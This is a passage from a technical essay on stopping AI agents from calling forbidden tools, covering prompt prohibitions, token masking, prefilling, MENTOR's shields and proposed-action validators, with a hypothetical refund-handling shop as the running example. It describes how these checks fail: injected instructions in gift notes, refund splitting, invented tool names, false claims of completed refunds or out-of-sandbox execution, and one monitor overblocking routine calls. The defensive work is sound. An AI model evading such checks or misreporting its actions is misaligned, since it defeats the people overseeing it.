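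$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

The violation rate rises from about 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have used to about 45% for one it was certain to use. A prohibition is therefore least reliable when the forbidden action is the obvious next step, such as a refund for a broken lamp.

Rana compared $P_1$ with $P_0$ to find out whether the prohibition itself made the forbidden word more likely. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it used the word on 624 of the 2,500 questions. The prohibition had raised the word's probability in 27.2% of these failures and 12.8% of the successes, or about one question in six overall. In another 39.9% of the failures, the prohibition had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the model from using the word. Most failures were therefore cases of weak suppression, in which the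 word was no more likely than before.

When the prohibition failed on a word that the model was unlikely to use anyway, it had typically raised the word's probability. Among the 1,004 questions with $P_0$ below 0.2, only 62 ended in failure, but in those 62 the prohibition raised the probability by an average of 0.41. Part of this increase is expected, because a failure is an answer that contains the word, which requires a high $P_1$. Even so, the increase suggests that a warning about an unlikely tool, such as `delete_customer`, could occasionally make the model more likely to call it.

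Rana then looked for the cause inside the model. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this doesn't explain why some runs failed. The two groups diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Rana replaced the model's internal state in single layers with the state from the run without the prohibition. In the last layer, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 where the model had obeyed. Where it had disobeyed, the same replacement in late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which fits the idea that the prohibition had been promoting the word. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first.

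In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 prompts containing "do not mention" and a common noun. They added up to 1,024 tokens of other text after the instruction and measured the noun's probability at the end. In most models, the noun was more likely shortly after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. The effect was strongest when the added text was on the same topic and weakest when it was repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little increase or even a decrease.

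Mann and colleagues' main measure compares a recent prohibition with a distant one, so part of the increase may come from the noun having appeared recently. Whether the mention or the prohibition causes the increase matters little for a harness, because substitution removes both. A more serious limitation is that they measured probabilities, not what the models wrote. Several of the nine models also had not been trained to follow instructions.

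Neither experiment involved tools, and a recent test with tools gave a very different result. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices and processing refunds. Each task asked the agent to complete every item in a queue, including one it couldn't complete within the rules, and gave it a forbidden tool that would have completed that item. In the invoice task this tool was `force_code`, which the prompt named and prohibited assistants from using.

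The agents never used the forbidden tool in 840 runs. In 30 runs, they learned that the tool would count towards the target while the item was still open, and they set the item aside anyway. Xu and Wu divided the runs into groups, and the 95% upper limit on the true rate of violations was 5.2% for groups of 56 runs and 3.5% for groups of 84. They didn't test a version of the tasks without the tool's name, so they didn't measure the effect of naming it directly. But since there were no violations, the name can't have done much harm in these tasks.

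So there is little evidence that mentioning a forbidden tool is dangerous when a capable model is doing ordinary work. The case for hiding the name is stronger when the model is small, or when it reads text written to mislead it, such as the claims of special authority in Uppala's tests. Xu and Wu didn't test such text.

| Method | What the model reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the definition | no instructions for calling the tool | the name may remain in the rest of the input |
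| Substitution | a marker in place of the name | the text loses information, and unlisted names get through |
| "Do not use `issue_refund`" | the name and a rule about it | the model may not follow the rule |

None of these experiments compared the three methods on tool names. The shop can combine removal with an instruction that doesn't name the tool, such as "The billing team handles refunds." Rana recommends this kind of wording but leaves testing it to future work.

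### The costs of changing the input during a run

Removing a tool definition before a session starts causes little trouble, but removing it halfway through causes two problems, which Ji (2025) describes in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* from his experience building the agent Manus.

One drawback of removing a tool's definition is that it invalidates most of the prompt cache. The cache lets a model's software reuse its work on an earlier request, but only up to the first token that differs. Tool definitions usually come near the start of the input, so removing one means processing nearly the whole conversation again. Ji gave the price of Claude Sonnet input in July 2025 as $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3 per million uncached tokens. At those prices, the input for a 20,000-token conversation costs 0.6 cents per request with the cache and 6 cents without it.

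A single handover from billing to triage would cost the shop a few cents. But a typical Manus task takes around 50 tool calls. If the tool list changed before each one, 50 requests of that size would cost 3 dollars instead of 30 cents, and responses would be slower. Input accounts for most of the processing in such an agent, since Manus reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes.

Removing tool definitions during a run can also confuse the model, because earlier calls to those tools remain in the input. Ji found that this often led the model to break the schema or invent actions unless the software constrained its output, though he gives no figures. He advises against adding or removing tools during a run unless absolutely necessary. Manus keeps all the definitions in place and prevents the model from writing the names of tools it shouldn't use at that step.

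Replacing forbidden tool names in the history with a marker removes the dangling names, but it also invalidates part of the cache. If the first refund call is 5,000 tokens into the conversation, replacing its name invalidates everything cached after that point. The marker also has to stay the same between requests, because one containing the time or a random number would invalidate the cache on every request.

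Ji observed that models tend to imitate the pattern of actions in their input, so a history with five refunds makes a sixth more likely. Summarizing the old calls in plain text breaks this pattern, but replacing the tool's name with a marker doesn't, and the model may call the marker instead. Ji also found that models are less likely to repeat a failed action if the failure stays in the input. The shop should therefore keep a record of each refused refund there, in words such as "The harness refused this request because triage sessions can't return money."

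### When a search returns a broken tool

If an agent searches for tools as it works, a harness can also hide a tool by keeping it out of the search results. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when such an agent can't get the tools it needs. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the agent sees only the tools its searches return. In the blocked condition, the harness removes selected tools from the results but leaves at least one way to solve each task.

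The benchmark replaces each of these tools with up to three substitutes. Two look like the original, but one returns an error and the other returns a useless value, such as "tuna" in response to a request for a refund's status. The third has a related but different function, given in its description.

Without blocking, GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks. This fell to around 30% in the standard blocked condition, where only one or two solutions remained, and to 11.36% when only the longest solution remained. These figures show how much the agents' success depends on the way a blocked tool fails, but not how much hiding tools alone would hurt performance, because the agents had to deal with substitutes as well as missing tools.

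Silent failures were the most harmful. When a tool returned a useless value, four of the models used that value in a later call in 42.2% of cases, but they never did this with an error message. The shop should therefore return a plain error when the agent calls a marker, because an empty result or a polite confirmation could lead the agent to continue as though it had made the refund. Tools with a different function made up at most 3% of the substitutes the models called.

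Even after a clear error, agents sometimes searched for tools that would have used the failed tool's output. Liu and colleagues wanted agents to find another route, which is the right response to a broken service. But if policy forbids refunds in triage, the shop doesn't want its agent to look for another way to move the money. The error should make clear that the action isn't permitted, so that the model doesn't treat the refusal as a temporary fault. It should also tell the model what to do instead. GPT-5.4 tended to give up. Without blocking, 77.3% of its failures ended with a statement that it couldn't determine the answer, although every task had a solution.

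### What the model can still write

A model can write a name that appears nowhere in its input. Tool names follow common patterns, so a model might guess that a shop's refund tool is called `issue_refund`. In Iyer's tests, the models saw 10 of 100 registered tools. They almost never called one of the other 90, but they invented names such as `grant_admin`. His registry was synthetic, and the prompts targeted tools that the models could see, so the result doesn't rule out correct guesses in a real shop with predictable names.

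The model can also infer the tool from a description. A triage prompt that explains how the billing team returns money, with an order number and an amount in dollars, gives the model most of what it needs to write a call, even if the harness has replaced every name. The name can also reach the model in a spelling that nobody listed or in a result that the harness didn't filter.

When one tool is hidden and others stay visible, the model may misuse a visible tool or invent a missing one. Yin and colleagues ran a second version of their test, in which the model had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted it as a hallucination if the model tried to use the irrelevant tool or made up a better one. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 36.2% of cases, compared with 4.1% when it had no tools. Qwen3-32B's rate also rose, to 46.6%.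 A triage agent that still has `search_orders` and `issue_receipt` is in a similar position when a customer asks for a refund.

A model may even claim to have made the refund without calling any tool. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors in tool-based answers, uses the label "Missing Tool" for answers that claim or offer an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a reservation. If the shop's agent tells the customer that her 40 dollars are on their way without making a call, no money has moved and the harness has nothing to reject. The shop would have to check the agent's messages to customers as well as its calls.

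Calls to hidden tools are easier to handle, because the harness can still check the name in each finished call against the permitted set.

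## How can a forbidden name be blocked while the model is writing?

A harness that controls the software running its model can act before there is a finished call to check, because the model writes a tool name one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

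and draws the next token according to them. Token masking sets the scores of chosen tokens to minus infinity before this conversion. Their probability becomes 0, and the other probabilities grow in proportion so that they still add up to 1. An instruction hidden in an order's gift note may raise the score of a forbidden token, but the mask overwrites that score.

Suppose the shop's triage agent has read the complaint about the broken lamp and has started to write a tool call. For simplicity, each tool name here consists of two tokens:

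| First token | Second token | Complete name | Probability of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_` (0.5) | `refund` (0.8) | `issue_refund` | 0.4 |
| `issue_` (0.5) | `receipt` (0.2) | `issue_receipt` | 0.1 |
| `search_` (0.3) | `orders` (1.0) | `search_orders` | 0.3 |
| `delete_` (0.2) | `customer` (1.0) | `delete_customer` | 0.2 |

Without a mask, the model would name a forbidden tool in 60% of its calls.

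### Which tokens to mask

The harness can mask `delete_` because it leads only to `delete_customer`. It has to wait for the next token after `issue_`, because that also begins the permitted name `issue_receipt`. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that enforces written procedures on agents, masks a token if the text so far plus that token can continue only into unsafe names. A name counts as unsafe only if every possible call to that tool is unsafe, so this rule would leave `issue_refund` available in billing, where small refunds are allowed.

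As stated, the rule works like a denylist. Grammar-constrained decoding works like an allowlist, because it masks every token that can't lead to a valid output. The two differ on invented names:

| Text so far | Next token | MENTOR's rule | Allowlist of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `issue_` | keep | keep |
| nothing | `delete_` | mask | mask |
| nothing | `refund_`, as in the invented `refund_customer` | keep | mask |
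| `issue_` | `refund` | mask | mask |
| `issue_` | `receipt` | keep | keep |

A model might write "refund" as one token or as `ref` and `und`, so a mask that blocks only the token `refund` would miss the two-token version. MENTOR works out the tokens for each name from the model's own tool-call format. Its masking code therefore needs rewriting for each new model, tokenizer or harness, and Anand and colleagues warn that a mismatch can make the model write unexpected tokens.

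Masking a name is much easier in a tool call than in ordinary text. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes an attempt to stop models from naming certain algorithms anywhere in their answers. A second model searched sample answers for names, aliases and recognisable misspellings, people reviewed the tokens that began them, and the team repeated the process for up to three rounds. For one small model, the mask for "Dijkstra" covered 42 tokens. The reviewers had to leave some tokens unmasked, such as the "0" that begins "0-1 BFS", because the model needed them for other purposes. In a tool call, the name has its own field and must match a registered tool exactly. The harness can apply the mask only in that field, so the model can still mention refunds in its reply to a customer.

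### Masking changes the choice among permitted tools

In the triage example, masking `delete_` leaves `issue_` and `search_` with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which become 0.625 and 0.375 after rescaling. If the model writes `issue_`, the mask then removes `refund`, so `receipt` has probability 1. The agent therefore calls `issue_receipt` with probability 0.625 and `search_orders` with probability 0.375.

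But the model originally gave `search_orders` three times the probability of `issue_receipt`. If the harness let the model write complete names and kept only the permitted ones, the probabilities would be $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$ for `issue_receipt` and $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ for `search_orders`, which is the model's original distribution conditioned on a permitted call. Masking blocks both forbidden names, but it also makes `issue_receipt` the more likely call, because `issue_receipt` receives the probability of the prefix `issue_`, most of which came from the refund call.

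| Tool | Original | Masked | Conditioned on a permitted call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| `delete_customer` | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| `issue_receipt` | 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| `search_orders` | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The distortion arises because a mask takes into account only whether a permitted ending exists, and not how likely the model is to reach it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction:

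$$p(t \mid \text{permitted}) = p(t)\,\frac{h(\text{text so far} + t)}{h(\text{text so far})}$$

Here $h$ is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would finish with a permitted output. In the example, $h$ is 0.4 at the start, 0.2 after `issue_` and 1 after `search_`. The formula gives $0.5 \times 0.2/0.4 = 0.25$ for `issue_` and $0.3 \times 1/0.4 = 0.75$ for `search_`, as before.

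The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 must be 00000, and a string that starts with 1 can continue in any way, so 17 strings are valid. A model that gives every string equal probability should write 00000 one time in 17. With a mask, it does so half the time, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask allows only more 0s.

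To measure the effect on a real model, Özgü and colleagues had Mistral-7B write logical formulas under 14 grammars. They compared the masked distribution $q$ with the conditional distribution $p$ by their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is 0 when the two are identical. It ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 across the grammars, so some cause almost no distortion. The triage example, at 0.29, falls within that range. Tool names weren't tested, so the size of the effect on real agents is unknown.

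The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the software draws complete outputs and discards the invalid ones. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), this preserves the conditional distribution but has no guaranteed limit on the number of attempts. The triage agent would need 2.5 attempts on average. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for complete outputs.

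Özgü and colleagues estimate $h$ with a small model trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, then add the logarithm of the estimate to each permitted token's score. Their simpler version matched or beat plain masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and cut the average divergence by a factor of about four. It took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for an older method based on repeated sampling. The results were less consistent on four database queries, and plain masking was best on one of them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check, and the problem remains there.

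These methods are necessary because a grammar usually permits too many outputs for their probabilities to be added up. A tool list is short enough that a harness could calculate the probability of every permitted name exactly, with some extra computation. The shop could also rename `issue_receipt` to `send_receipt`. If each tool kept the same probability, the first token would be `issue_` with probability 0.4, `search_` 0.3, `delete_` 0.2 and `send_` 0.1. Masking `issue_` and `delete_` would then leave 0.75 for the search and 0.25 for the receipt, with no distortion.

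Even the conditional distribution may not be what the shop wants. The model may have started a tool call mainly to make a refund, and by the time the mask takes effect, it can no longer write to the customer instead. A harness that uses masking should therefore tell the model about the restriction before the reply begins.

### Prefilled replies and shared prefixes

Ji's agent Manus keeps all its tool definitions in the input and uses masking to limit which tools the model can choose at each step. A state machine (code that tracks the agent's stage) determines which actions are available. For example, when a user sends a new message, Manus has to reply before it takes any action.

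Much of this control comes from prefilling, in which the harness writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Ji describes three modes:

| Mode | What the harness writes | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | the marker that opens the model's turn | reply in text or call any tool |
| Required | the same, plus the marker that opens a tool call | call any tool |
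| Specified | the same, plus the start of the call, such as `{"name": "browser_` | call a tool whose name starts with `browser_` |

The last mode works because Manus gives related tools the same prefix. All its browser tools start with `browser_` and its command-line tools with `shell_`, so the harness can select a whole group without computing a new mask for every token.

The shop's current names don't suit this method, because a permitted tool and a forbidden one both start with `issue_`. The shop could rename the two permitted tools `triage_search_orders` and `triage_issue_receipt`, give the others different prefixes, and start every call in triage with `{"name": "triage_`. Since all registered names with this prefix are permitted, the model would choose between them with their original relative probabilities. But it could still invent a name such as `triage_refund`, and it couldn't reply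 in text. A prefill can also select only one prefix at a time, so if the refund tool were called `billing_issue_refund`, a billing session that needed all three tools would require a mask.

A developer who uses a hosted model usually can't apply a mask directly. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out services such as OpenAI's because they didn't provide the full next-token distribution. Hosted interfaces now offer a setting with a similar purpose, which lets the developer send the full tool list and name the subset that the model may use for that request. OpenAI calls this setting `allowed_tools`, and Google's Gemini interface has one called `allowedFunctionNames`. mistral.rs' *OpenAI-compatible allowed_tools tool choice* demonstrates OpenAI's version on an open-source server. Concentrate AI's *Tool calling*, the documentation for a commercial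 gateway, describes two modes for such a subset. In "auto" mode the model may skip the tools, and in "required" mode it must call at least one. The provider decides how to enforce these settings, so the harness should still check the name in each call it receives.

Changing these settings may invalidate the prompt cache. According to a reply in *Different configTool on every API request*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Gemini request that uses explicitly cached content can't also change the tool settings. The suggested workaround is a separate cache for each set of permitted tools. On OpenAI's forum, a user in *Problem with tool_choice causing caching issues* reports losing the entire cache after changing the tool choice between requests. Forum posts are weak evidence and the services may have changed, so a developer should compare the number of cached tokens before and after changing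 the settings.

### Turning a written manual into a mask

The triage mask needs only a list of names, but many rules depend on what the agent has already done. MENTOR derives such rules from a procedural manual written for people. In Anand and colleagues' example, a company's travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and restricts business class to urgent trips with no economy seat available.

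One language model translates the manual into formal rules, and another writes sample sequences of calls and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the rules with the labels, and the models revise them until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. The rules about order use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For a trip from $x$ to $y$, the first rule is

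$$\neg\,\text{booked}(x,y)\;\,\mathbf{W}\;\,\text{checked\_distance}(x,y)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until", so the agent must not book the trip until it has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it can never book. Other rules require actions, such as completing the requested booking before the agent finishes. MENTOR expresses limits on arguments as logical conditions, and a solver program finds values that satisfy them.

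MENTOR then treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. For each position, it identifies unsafe tools, which would break a rule immediately or make a violation unavoidable later, and progressing tools, which help fulfil an outstanding duty. At the start of the travel task, both booking tools are unsafe and the distance check is progressing. The call that ends the task, `done`, is also unsafe until the booking has succeeded. During a run, another language model, the labeler, converts the user's request and any free-text results into the fixed labels that the rules use.

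MENTOR can apply its decisions in two ways. The prompt shield blocks a forbidden call and returns a message with the relevant rule and a specific call to make instead. The token shield also acts while the model is writing, by changing the probability of each token $t$:

$$\tilde p(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \text{ is masked} \\ p(t) + \eta\, b_t & \text{if } t \text{ is boosted} \\ p(t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

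It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The boosted tokens are those that continue a progressing call. The experiments set the strength $\eta$ to 0.5. The counter $b_t$ starts at 1 and increases at each step where the agent doesn't make the progressing call.

If the shop used this formula in triage and counted only the search as progress, `delete_` would fall to 0, `issue_` would stay at 0.5 and `search_` would rise to 0.8. After rescaling, the agent would search with probability 0.62. If it sent a receipt instead and the model's original probabilities stayed the same, the probability of a search at the next step would be 0.72. The boost is meant to move the agent towards completing its task, though here it also counteracts the distortion from masking.

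### How the two shields performed

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and measured Pass^5, the probability that all five runs succeed. This is a demanding measure, because an agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs succeeds five times in a row only 33% of the time. Their main benchmark, MANTRA, has 191 tasks in four areas: office operations, a game that includes treating patients, a shop and an airline.

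The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four open models, and Qwen3.6 27B, the largest. The paper gives two different sets of figures for agents without a shield, so the table includes both.

| Area | Model | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Llama 3.1 | 6% or 0% | 21% | 38% |
| Operations | Qwen3.6 | 60% or 62% | 70% | 66% |
| Game | Llama 3.1 | 21% or 7% | 9% | 42% |
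| Game | Qwen3.6 | 53% or 56% | 65% | 58% |
| Shop | Llama 3.1 | 5% in both | 18% | 30% |
| Shop | Qwen3.6 | 21% or 39% | 39% | 18% |
| Airline | Llama 3.1 | 20% or 34% | 36% | 57% |
| Airline | Qwen3.6 | 52% or 50% | 64% | 55% |

The token shield was better for Llama in all four areas, and the prompt shield was better for Qwen3.6. In one task, for example, Llama had to treat a patient with low magnesium and tried to give him milk without checking the inventory. The prompt shield blocked the call and suggested `check_inventory`, but Llama did not follow the suggestion. It tried other calls and repeated the blocked one, and the patient went untreated. The token shield prevented Llama from writing `give_food` and boosted `check_inventory`. Llama then found cheese and completed the treatment.

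The two sets of unshielded figures differ by up to 19 percentage points for the same model and area, so small differences in the table aren't reliable. In the shop tasks, the prompt shield either raised Qwen3.6's score by 18 points or didn't change it, depending on which unshielded figure is correct.

The token shield's advantage for weak models also didn't hold on AgentOrca, a second benchmark. Without a shield, Llama 3.1 scored 0% in both banking and healthcare. The token shield raised its scores to 43% in banking and 59% in healthcare, but the prompt shield raised them to 76% and 85%. So a weak model can sometimes follow written advice well, and a builder who can use either shield should test both.

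Anand and colleagues used only the prompt shield for the hosted models GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On MANTRA, the shield raised Pass^5, the share of tasks completed in all five runs, by 14 to 27 points for GPT-5.4 mini and by 3 to 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the airline tasks, it made Claude Haiku 4.5 more consistent without changing its 67% success rate in individual runs, and Pass^5 rose from 55% to 64%.

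MENTOR was also compared with three other systems. AgentSpec applies fixed rules, which MENTOR's translation process wrote for this test. Progent uses a language model to write and revise rules during the run, and DynaGuard uses one to judge each call. On the operations tasks, Gemma 4, another open model, scored 51% without protection, 62% with AgentSpec, 47% with Progent and 28% with DynaGuard. With MENTOR's prompt shield, it scored 72% or 77%, depending on the labeler. AgentSpec did better than the prompt shield in some comparisons. For example, Qwen3.6's success rate in single runs of the operations tasks was 84% with AgentSpec and 79% with the prompt shield.

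The other systems often blocked a call without suggesting an alternative. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 consecutive calls from Gemma 4, including simple lookups, because it wrongly interpreted the manual as requiring the user's confirmation first. A bare token mask could cause the same problem, since it prevents a call without giving the model a reason.

MENTOR depends heavily on the models that write its rules and label its data. Llama 3.1 with the prompt shield succeeded in all three runs on 38% of the operations tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, but on only 11% when Qwen3.8 wrote them. The choice of labeler made an even larger difference. On the game tasks, Qwen3 8B scored 80% on the same measure with GPT-4.1 as the labeler and 2% with gpt-oss. A mask enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one, so the shop would need to test its rules before using them to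 block tokens.

The token shield also made some runs longer. On the airline tasks, Llama proposed an average of 27.9 calls per task with the token shield and 6.3 with the prompt shield. Some of the token-shield runs must have passed 25 calls, the point at which MENTOR stops blocking `done` even if duties remain. On the operations tasks, Llama took 2.26 seconds per proposed call with the token shield and 0.59 seconds without a shield.

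### Permitted arguments in a forbidden combination

MENTOR checks every finished call, even when the token shield has already restricted what the model could write, because the shield restricts each argument separately. Suppose a customer has two orders, a $40 lamp (order 1042) and a $90 rug (order 1043). Both order numbers are valid, and each amount is correct for one of the orders, so the shield would allow a $90 refund for the lamp.

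Numerical limits are also difficult to enforce token by token. If the model has written `15`, the amount could end there or become 150, which is over the shop's limit. MENTOR masks a token only if it would complete a value already identified as unsafe from the history or MENTOR's own earlier advice. The mask would miss an excessive amount that appears in neither place, so the check on the finished call has to catch it.

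Wrong arguments can be common even in runs that appear successful. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer for a patient-registration benchmark didn't check the arguments of tool calls. In 68% of the runs scored as successful for Qwen3 8B without a shield, the agent had registered a patient with details that didn't match its own lookups. With the prompt shield, which checks those details in the finished call, none of the successful runs had this error.

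### When an output format blocks every tool call

A mask intended for another purpose can also stop an agent from using its tools. Many applications require the model's answer to follow a JSON schema, and the software often enforces this with a mask. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) tested the effect of turning on tools and such a response format in the same request, but didn't test masks on tool names.

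Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and six open models a sales inquiry to analyse and told them to look up the buyer and the product. When the models had only tools, every model called them in all five runs. When they had both tools and a response format, the open models made no tool calls, while GPT-5.4-mini still made them in every run. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini's provider may enforce the format differently.

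A trace of the failure in SGLang, a program for running open models, showed that the mask caused it. The schema requires the reply to start with `{`, but a Qwen model starts a tool call with a marker that begins with `<`. The mask therefore removed the marker, however likely the model was to write it. This explains why neither the `required` setting for tool calls nor further training on up to 6,000 examples made a difference. Schemas with only one to three fields had the same effect. The trace covers one version of SGLang and Qwen's format, so it is less certain that the other models failed for the same reason.

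The failure is easy to miss because the answers still follow the schema. Some models returned empty lists, and one filled in the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Others wrote in their answers that they needed to search, although they couldn't. In the shop, a response format could similarly make the agent report an order's status without looking it up.

Li and colleagues solved the problem with two passes. In the first, the model can call tools and has no required format. In the second, it receives the results and writes the formatted answer without tools. In their tests, this restored tool calls to 100% of runs and kept every answer valid, but it required an extra model call and more input tokens. The main comparison used a single prompt with five runs per condition, but more than 200 further queries to one of the Qwen models also produced no tool calls when tools and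 the required format were both on. They propose that future software could instead use a grammar that permits either a tool call or a formatted answer.

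## What does a validator check once an action has been proposed?

A proposed-action validator is code or a model that checks a complete tool call before the harness passes it on. Allowlists and masks work mainly on names, but a validator uses the name, the arguments and the session's history together. It can therefore apply billing's 100-dollar limit and detect that a 90-dollar refund is for the rug, not the lamp.

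### The sequence of checks

For a billing session, the shop's validator could work like this:

```text
validate(proposal, session):
    call = parse(proposal)
    if call is not one tool name with one set of arguments:
        return CORRECT("Write the call again as valid JSON.")

    if call.name not in session.permitted:
        return DENY("That tool is not available in this session.")

    schema = schemas[call.name]
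    if call.arguments has a name that schema does not declare:
        return CORRECT("Use only the arguments in the definition.")
    if an argument is missing or has the wrong type:
        return CORRECT("Give every required argument in the right type.")

    args = standard_form(call.arguments)

    if call.name == "issue_refund":
        if args.amount_usd <= 0 or args.amount_usd > 100:
            return DENY("Pass refunds over 100 dollars to a supervisor.")
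        order = session.orders_found.get(args.order_id)
        if order does not exist:
            return CORRECT("Search for this order first.")
        if args.amount_usd > order.price_usd:
            return CORRECT("This is more than the order cost.")
        if session.refunded_usd + args.amount_usd > 100:
            return ASK("Refunds in this session would exceed 100 dollars.")

    return ALLOW(call.name, args)
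```

`ALLOW` passes the call on, `DENY` refuses it, `ASK` holds it until a person decides, and `CORRECT` returns it to the model with advice.

The order matters because each check depends on earlier ones. The validator needs the tool's name to select a schema, and it must check that an amount is a number before comparing it with 100. The name has to match exactly, because a lenient match could turn an invented name into a call to a real tool, as Iyer's near-miss router did.

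The shop's definition of `issue_refund` declares only `order_id` and `amount_usd`, but a standard JSON Schema check accepts extra arguments unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false. To reject them, the shop has to add that setting or compare the argument names itself. Dropping an extra argument and running the rest of the call would be a mistake, because the model might then tell the customer that the argument had taken effect.

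The validator puts values in standard form before any rule compares them, so `1042`, `#1042` and ` 1042` all become the same order number. Without this step, a rule can miss a value it should block. For example, a sample hook in the Claude Agent SDK documentation stops the agent from writing to files whose path ends in `/.env`, but the comparison fails on Windows paths because they contain backslashes. The validator returns the standardised arguments with its approval, and the harness should use them so that the tool receives exactly what the validator checked.

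Suppose a customer in a billing session has received a broken chair that cost 80 dollars (order 1050) and a broken table that cost 400 (order 1051). The agent has found both orders and made no refunds. The validator would treat four possible proposals as follows:

| Proposal | Check that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund`, order 1050, 80 dollars | passes all of them | allow |
| `issue_refund`, order 1051, 400 dollars | limit on the amount | deny |
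| `refund_customer`, order 1050, 80 dollars | name | deny |
| `issue_refund`, order 1050, 80 dollars, `skip_review: true` | schema | send back for correction |

The 400-dollar refund is for the right order and the right amount, so only the limit stops it. If the model then split it into four refunds of 100 dollars, the first would go through, and the rule about the session's total would hold the second for a person to review. A limit on single calls would have let all four through.

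### Arguments that the schema doesn't declare

Models rarely add arguments like `skip_review`, even when a task seems to need them. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models six tools with short schemas. Five of the tools also had risky hidden parameters, such as `delete` for a file manager and `bcc` for a messaging tool, which the server in the scenario would accept. The tasks called for these parameters, and one of the two system prompts told the model to try its best with the tool even if the listed parameters didn't cover the task. With four phrasings of each task, there were 768 test cases.

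A risky hidden parameter appeared in 6 calls (0.78%). All six came from Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and none from the eight proprietary models. The rate was 0.60% when the system prompt told models to submit only listed parameters and 0.93% with the other prompt, a difference of about one call. These numbers are too small to show that the instruction helped. The check is still worth having, because it only requires comparing names and a single accepted `delete` could do a lot of damage.

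Alam and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, in 65.95% of cases, the text accompanying the call claimed or implied a privilege that the model didn't have. For example, Llama 3.1 8B passed only the declared `code` argument to a tool that runs programs, but wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox. A real server would still have run it inside. Alam and colleagues interpret such claims as unsafe intent that a check on parameters misses. But the task had asked the model to run the code outside the sandbox, so some of these claims may just repeat the request. A keyword filter and GPT-4o-mini identified the claims, and no tool ran. The result is better evidence that models misdescribe their calls than that the calls are dangerous.

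As the example shows, a schema can require that `code` is text, but it can't determine what the program will do. If the shop's receipt tool had a free-text `message` argument, a valid call could still send the customer a message promising a refund.

### Where the validator attaches

Current frameworks let a developer insert a validator between the model's output and the tool. *Interventions*, from the documentation for the open-source framework Strands Agents, describes the design closest to the pseudocode above. A handler can return `Proceed` or `Deny`. It can also return `Confirm`, which waits for a person; `Guide`, which cancels the call and gives the model advice; or `Transform`, which changes the call, for example to remove a social security number from an email.

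Microsoft Agent Framework and LangChain, another open-source framework, wrap the validator around the tool. LangChain's `wrap_tool_call` gives the validator the request and a `handler` function that runs the tool. The validator can call `handler` or return a message in place of the tool's result. In Microsoft's version, the validator blocks a call by setting the result itself instead of continuing to the tool.

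| Framework | Where the validator attaches | To let a call continue | To stop a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents | `before_tool_call` | return `Proceed` | return `Deny` or `Guide` |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | function middleware | await `call_next()` | set `context.result` and return |
| Claude Agent SDK | `PreToolUse` hook | return `{}` | return `deny` with a reason |
| LangChain | `wrap_tool_call` | call `handler(request)` | return a message without calling `handler` |

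In the Claude Agent SDK, a hook that returns `{}` leaves the decision to the other permission rules. A hook can also return `allow`, `deny`, `ask` or `defer`. Returning `defer` ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later. If several hooks disagree, `deny` takes priority, followed by `defer`, `ask` and `allow`. The developer can attach a hook to particular tools by name, but the hook's own code has to read the arguments. GitHub's Copilot SDK has a similar hook that returns `allow`, `deny` or `ask`.

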